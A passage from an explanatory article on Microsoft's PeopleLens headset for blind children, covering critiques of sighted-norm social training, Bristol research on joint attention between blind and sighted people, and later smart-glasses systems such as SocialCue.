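Maestro rewards a child for facing people. Sighted people expect this in conversation, but a blind child can listen well with his head down. Critics object that social skills training teaches blind children to behave in ways that make sighted people comfortable.

In the CHI paper, Morrison and colleagues concede that the bodily orientations they valued in TH "arguably align with sighted norms", and they call for research into more varied ways of showing mutual attention. In the pilot, the 13-year-old's parent found it emotional to watch him in the headset because his whole demeanour seemed more natural, but wondered how much of this came from "my ingrained social expectations as a sighted person".

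Battich (2021), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, cites a psychologist who suggested in 1977 that blind children should train in eye contact and facing people because this makes things easier for the sighted. He calls the suggestion "particularly egregious". In a post for the American Foundation for the Blind (2023), the foundation's research director, who is blind, describes the social skills lessons she had at school in the 1990s. She learned to perform for her teachers and came to believe that her social difficulties were her own fault. The lessons did not make playground games accessible or persuade her sighted classmates to include her. She was writing about social skills training in general, not the PeopleLens, but an adult could easily use Maestro in the same way.

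Research on infants supports part of the objection. Akhtar and Gernsbacher (2008), in *On Privileging the Role of Gaze in Infant Social Cognition*, argue that a child can be engaged without making eye contact, and that touch and voice may matter as much. They cite a study in which looking made up 43% of what mothers in Boston did towards their babies, but only 1% among Gusii mothers in Kenya, who held and touched their babies more. They do not claim that gaze is unimportant. Battich, Fairhurst and Deroy (2020), in *Coordinating attention requires coordinated senses*, warn that tests based on gaze can underestimate children with sensory impairments. A blind child rolling Play-Doh can share it with an adult by guiding the adult's hand.

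Blind children's difficulty with joint attention, in which two people knowingly attend to the same thing, may not come only from the tests. In *Joint Attention and Play Development in Toddlers with Severe Visual Impairment*, Cotuk Yucel and Ozdemir (2026) used toys with distinctive textures and sounds to compare 17 blind toddlers with 20 sighted ones at a similar stage of language development. The blind toddlers scored lower in every category of joint attention. Even this adapted test counted turning the head or body towards a sound as a response, so it may have missed a child who went still to listen. Still, the gap was large enough to be a good reason to offer blind children some help with sharing attention, though it is not evidence that they should learn to do so by facing people.

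### How much the child chooses

Morrison and colleagues reply that a structured game need not prescribe how children behave. They contrast their games with augmented-reality systems for autistic children that impose specific behaviours. In the PeopleLens games, children explore what happens when they turn to somebody, and they decide whom to approach. The 11-year-old chose looking at others as a learning goal in discussion with his educator. The oldest said the headset gave him more freedom and that he could "just say hi to people". None of the boys said anyone was forcing him to behave in a certain way.

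This is a good answer as far as the choice of person goes. A boy who usually waits for others to come to him gets to run the orchestra, and he can ignore the trombone player if he likes. But he can't choose how to show his attention, because a player responds only when he faces them. The technology limits him further, since the cameras are on his head and need a view of the other person's face. A child who would rather turn an ear towards the speaker, as TH used to do with his grandmother, benefits less from the device.

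The lack of complaints is also weak evidence. The team tried to discourage polite answers by asking the boys to describe the PeopleLens to a friend and say whether they would keep it, but the educators read out the questions. The educators spoke of constant reminders to the boys to keep their heads up or look at another child. The boys did not mention these reminders, perhaps because they didn't mind them or because they had heard them all their lives. When the educators described success, they began with specific skills such as meeting people's gaze. Exploration could easily turn back into the old lesson about sitting up straight.

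There is still a case for teaching blind children what facing somebody means. Wieland and colleagues observe that people often treat eye contact as the default cue for attention and turn-taking when blind and sighted people work together. A child who knows this can face a stranger to get their attention and not bother among friends. Teaching can probably produce the behaviour. In *Teaching Social Skills to Children and Adolescents with Visual Impairments*, Caron, Barras and colleagues (2023) reviewed 32 studies with 397 participants and found that most reported gains in the skills they targeted. The studies varied too much for the reviewers to recommend a particular method, and showing that children perform a skill better does not resolve the foundation's complaint about how it felt to learn it.

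The games would meet the objection better if sighted players had more to learn. Morrison and colleagues admit that the learning aims were mainly for the blind child, while classmates mostly got fun and novelty. Sighted players would also have to adapt in a version of Maestro where they had to get the conductor's attention without relying on sight, by saying his name or touching his arm.

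## A lighter headset and the study of joint attention, 2022 to 2026

The pilot had shown that a wheeled server case gets in the way at home or at school. In March 2022 Microsoft announced a PeopleLens that needed only a smartphone, connected by cable to a pair of Nreal Light augmented-reality glasses. Greener (2022), in *Nreal, Microsoft Support Blind Children with AR*, described this as a partnership between the two companies, but Morrison and colleagues mentioned only Nreal's glasses in their announcement, not a partnership. The glasses sat on the child's forehead, so they did not cover the face or block any remaining sight.

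The team had also changed the rules for the sounds. A bump now signalled a person up to 10 metres away. The person's name followed only if they had registered, were within four metres and had both ears visible to the software, which tends to rule out anyone standing side-on. The woodblocks began after the system had detected somebody for one second without identifying them, and a click meant the person was not registered. The headset could also alert the child when someone looked at them, which TH's final version had not done.

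The gap between the two distances matters in a large room. If children were spread evenly around a sports hall, 84% of those close enough to cause a bump would be too far away for the system to name (1 − (4/10)² = 0.84). The wearer would know that the hall was full of people but would have to walk up to most of them to find out who they were.

Morrison and colleagues also described what data the system keeps about faces. People registered by taking several photographs of themselves with the phone. The software converted these into a list of numbers without storing the pictures. Other face-recognition systems use different numbers, so they could not use the list to recognise the same person. The headset saved no video. This answers part of the question that the work at TH's school left open, but the system still keeps a record of each registered child's face that can identify the child.

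In the announcement, the team also sought to recruit children in the UK aged 5 to 11, who would each use the device for three months from September 2022 with a teacher's support. The University of Bristol would lead this work as part of a larger study in several stages. No evaluation of the size the team had hoped for seems to have followed. The main published results come from Katherine Jones, a doctoral student at Bristol who had helped write the paper on the games, and address a narrower question than whether the PeopleLens works.

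### What Morrison expected of it

In the announcement, Morrison and colleagues described the moment when a child realises that they can start a conversation because they spotted someone first, or quieten a talkative brother by looking away. Morrison said in a June 2022 episode of *Tools for Success*, a podcast from the American sight-loss charity Lighthouse Guild, that once children understood they had this power, the team often saw a significant change in the children's ability to locate people and engage with them.

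She was more cautious about attention, saying the team was "still gathering evidence" that the device helped children build it up but had "strong indications" from its current studies. She also said many people found such technologies helpful because they "take the cognitive load off" keeping track of everyone nearby, freeing users to concentrate on other things. A blind child working in a group of four may put so much effort into finding out who is there and what they are doing that little is left for the lesson.

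That is plausible, but listening to the headset also takes effort, as TH's exhaustion in the laboratory had shown. The device reduces a child's mental load only if it saves more work than it creates. Both amounts are small at a quiet table and large in a busy classroom, so the net effect is hard to predict without trying it.

The host, Cal Roberts, asked whether children were meant to wear the headset all the time. Morrison replied that complete dependence on technology was never a great idea, and that most of the research aimed to build skills that children could then use with their other senses. This aim is more ambitious than the one in the 2021 design paper, which had compared the PeopleLens to aids that help only while they are present. To test whether children keep these skills, researchers would have to observe them after they take the headset off.

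### How joint attention starts

Joint attention occurs when two people attend to the same thing and each knows that the other is doing so, as when a toddler points at a bird and hears a parent say "Bird." Two strangers who happen to notice the same bird do not have joint attention if neither knows that the other is watching it. Researchers often describe joint attention as a triad of two people and the thing they share.

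*Who Leads and Who Follows* (2025), a study of infants, distinguishes following another person's gaze and gestures from initiating joint attention, which it defines as using gestures and eye contact to direct others' attention. A sighted child who has found a beetle can catch a friend's eye, point at the beetle and then glance back to check that the friend is looking. A blind child can say "look at this" and still not know whether the friend has turned round, is busy with something else or has gone.

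Joint attention does not require sight. Musicians attend together to the music they are making, as *The Nature of Joint Attention* points out. For *Joint engagement in infants and its relationship to their visual impairment measurements*, researchers filmed 20 infants with various degrees of visual impairment in half-hour sessions of free play with their caregivers. All the infants spent some time sharing an interest with their caregiver. But a caregiver at play is close by, knows the child well and has nobody else to attend to, none of which is usually true of a classmate.

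Morrison and colleagues wrote in 2022 that research on visual impairment had no framework for joint attention after the age of three. Most of the children they wanted to help were at school, so Jones began by finding out what joint attention between blind and sighted people is like.

### Voids

Jones, Leonards and Metatla (2024), in *I Don't Really Get Involved In That Way*, interviewed ten blind or visually impaired adults about sharing attention with sighted people. The adults had few meaningful experiences of it. Instead, they described what the researchers call voids, where a lack of feedback prevented them from engaging. Groups made the voids worse, and the adults felt responsible for filling the silence.

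The researchers also analysed videos of four blind or visually impaired children with eight sighted partners during activities suited to joint attention. Families had probably emailed in the videos in response to Bristol's notice, *Family Interactions and Blind Children Research Study*, on WonderBaby, a website for parents of blind children. According to Jones's doctoral thesis, completed in December 2025 with Morrison as one of her supervisors, the partners were parents or carers. The children mostly turned towards the object, while the adults mostly turned towards the child. Even these adults, who knew the children well, used gestures the children could not see and speech they could not follow.

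Jones, Leonards and Metatla conclude that the other person was missing from the usual triad of two people and an object. This conclusion needs some care, because a blind child who faces a toy may be listening closely to the parent beside it. The finding that the adults relied on gestures is more secure, because the parents had chosen to take part in research on this subject and knew they were being filmed, which would have given them strong reason to avoid gesturing.

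For the thesis, Jones also interviewed six blind or visually impaired adults and six sighted adults about how they start joint attention. The blind adults found it easier with other blind people, because both had learned the same habits of communication. The sighted adults had noticed voids too, especially in groups, but did not realise how much they helped to create them or how strongly the voids affected the other person. If two blind people can manage well together, the trouble must come partly from a mismatch of habits between blind and sighted people, and a headset worn by only one of them can correct only part of that mismatch.

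### The headset in a classroom

In *Put Your Hands Up*, Jones, Morrison and colleagues (2025) followed five children with mixed visual abilities over time. A teacher led the class through activities that gave the children many chances to share attention, and they experimented with an "AI-powered headset", which Wieland and colleagues identify as the PeopleLens.

The researchers used interaction analysis, which involves going through an encounter moment by moment to see how each person's words and movements affect what the next person does. This suits the study of joint attention because, to start it, one child has to do something to get another's attention, and the other has to respond in a way the first can notice. Counting how often a blind child turned her head would miss the other child's response.

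The children responded differently to these attempts depending on how complex the situation was, and the headset added to the complexity. It also changed how often the children tried to start joint attention and how others reacted when they did.

A change in the number of attempts is hard to judge by itself. A child who hears three names may call out more often, which is good if the others answer but discouraging if they are busy. She may also call out less because she is waiting for the next name. The effect on the sighted children also matters, because they have to deal with a classmate who is listening to sounds they cannot hear.

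Jones's thesis describes a case study of one girl, blind from birth, with sighted peers. This is probably the same study, in which case the other four children in the classroom were sighted. Jones compared what happened with and without the headset, which is a better comparison than the earlier one between TH in a laboratory and TH at a family lunch. But the study included only one blind child, who might have found the headset less demanding after a year of daily use, and another child might have reacted differently from the start.

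All the children, including the sighted ones, showed signs of mental overload as the activity around them became more dynamic. In simpler situations the sighted children told the girl what was going on, but they stopped as things got busier, when she most needed to know. At one point she tried to get her classmates' attention in a room they had already left.

The PeopleLens was meant to prevent episodes like this. The episode is a good argument for building such a headset if the girl was not wearing one at the time, but a serious failure if she was, because a child who hears no names may conclude that her friends are facing away when they have left. Either way, any of the children could have prevented it by telling her they were going outside.

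### What became of the claim about mental load

The classroom results count against Morrison's suggestion that the device frees children from having to keep track of people. In a lively classroom, the setting she had in mind, the headset gave the children one more thing to deal with. The researchers had little reason to look for this result, because Morrison co-authored the paper and Microsoft sponsored the thesis.

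The evidence is inconclusive, because a more complex situation is not necessarily more tiring for everyone in it, and Jones inferred the children's overload from their behaviour. But there is independent support for the premise that blind people carry a heavy load in groups. Wieland and colleagues interviewed 17 people with visual impairments, who said the continual work of following a group divided their attention and wore them out, sometimes until they withdrew. A device that reduced this load would be worth having, but the PeopleLens has not been shown to do so.

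Morrison's claim that children gain a sense of agency is less affected. A child can discover that turning away ends a conversation even if the headset is tiring to use, and comments from the boys and their educators in the pilot gave some support for this. But a child can also choose to start a conversation and get no reply. Jones's work suggests that the reply depends heavily on the sighted children, whom the games had taught little.

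### A framework for the whole group

Jones and colleagues used their findings to develop a framework for how joint attention starts between blind and sighted people. According to the thesis, each person brings habits of communication learned over years, and a sighted child's habits rely on looking and pointing. The child can adapt these habits for a blind classmate, for example by saying her name first or telling her who has just sat down. This takes effort, and so does following a busy room. When there is too much to follow, the child goes back to looking and pointing, which leaves the blind classmate without cues she can perceive.

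On this account, telling sighted children to be more considerate would help only to a point, because they may know what to do and still be unable to keep it up. Giving the blind child more information has a similar limit, because she also has to follow a busy room. The thesis concludes that technology has to take account of the whole triad. It should support both independence, so that a blind child can start an interaction without an adult's help, and interdependence, meaning that the children keep one another informed.

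The strip of lights on the PeopleLens was an early step in this direction, but it did not prompt sighted children to say anything. A device that followed the thesis's advice more fully might signal to a group that a blind classmate was trying to speak to them, or remind them to tell her before they walked off. Wieland and colleagues found that when people cannot use eye contact to show whose turn it is to speak, saying the person's name matters a great deal, and a teacher can do that without a computer.

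### The project and its successors in 2026

In the podcast, Morrison hoped that the hardware would soon be publicly available. As of December 2026, Microsoft does not appear to have released the PeopleLens, which remains a research prototype. Microsoft Research lists *Put Your Hands Up* under Teachable AI Experiences, a project on systems that people can teach to fit their own needs. Morrison also said in 2022 that special devices for blind people were useful for trying out ideas, but that the results should become part of the tools everyone uses.

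Smart glasses have since become a large field, and many of the aids for blind people handle one defined task. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, includes systems that help blind wearers fill in paper forms or collect parcels from public lockers. Another system, LifeInsight, answers questions about what is in view. Thirteen blind and low-vision people tried it, and 63 of their 78 attempts succeeded. The survey also describes SocialMind, which suggests what the wearer might say next in a conversation, though it is not specifically for blind people. The PeopleLens team had deliberately left that decision to the child.

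*SocialCue* (Bossio Botero, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent system most similar to the PeopleLens, a prototype for blind and low-vision people built on a Meta Quest 3 headset. It also uses spatial audio to tell the wearer who is nearby, but it adds people's facial expressions, activities, hair and clothing. A wearer can therefore recognise a woman in a green coat when she comes back, even if her face was never registered. The wearer can ask for these details by button, gesture or voice, or keep facing someone to hear progressively more about them. The headset can also give one chosen detail automatically after the wearer has faced a person for three seconds.

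The five blind and low-vision people who helped with the design did not want constant narration, which fits what TH's sessions had shown. They also wanted to use the system discreetly, and one asked for a button hidden on the frame. The lights on the PeopleLens, by contrast, work only if other people notice them. An adult at a party may prefer not to draw attention to an assistive device, but a child in a classroom may need her classmates to know what it can and cannot detect.

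A wrong guess about a stranger's race or mood could do more harm than a wrong name, and the wearer could not easily check it. SocialCue also sends its camera images to remote servers, and its designers have not resolved how this affects the privacy of the people in view. Bossio Botero and colleagues plan field studies but have not yet tested whether the system helps anyone join a conversation.
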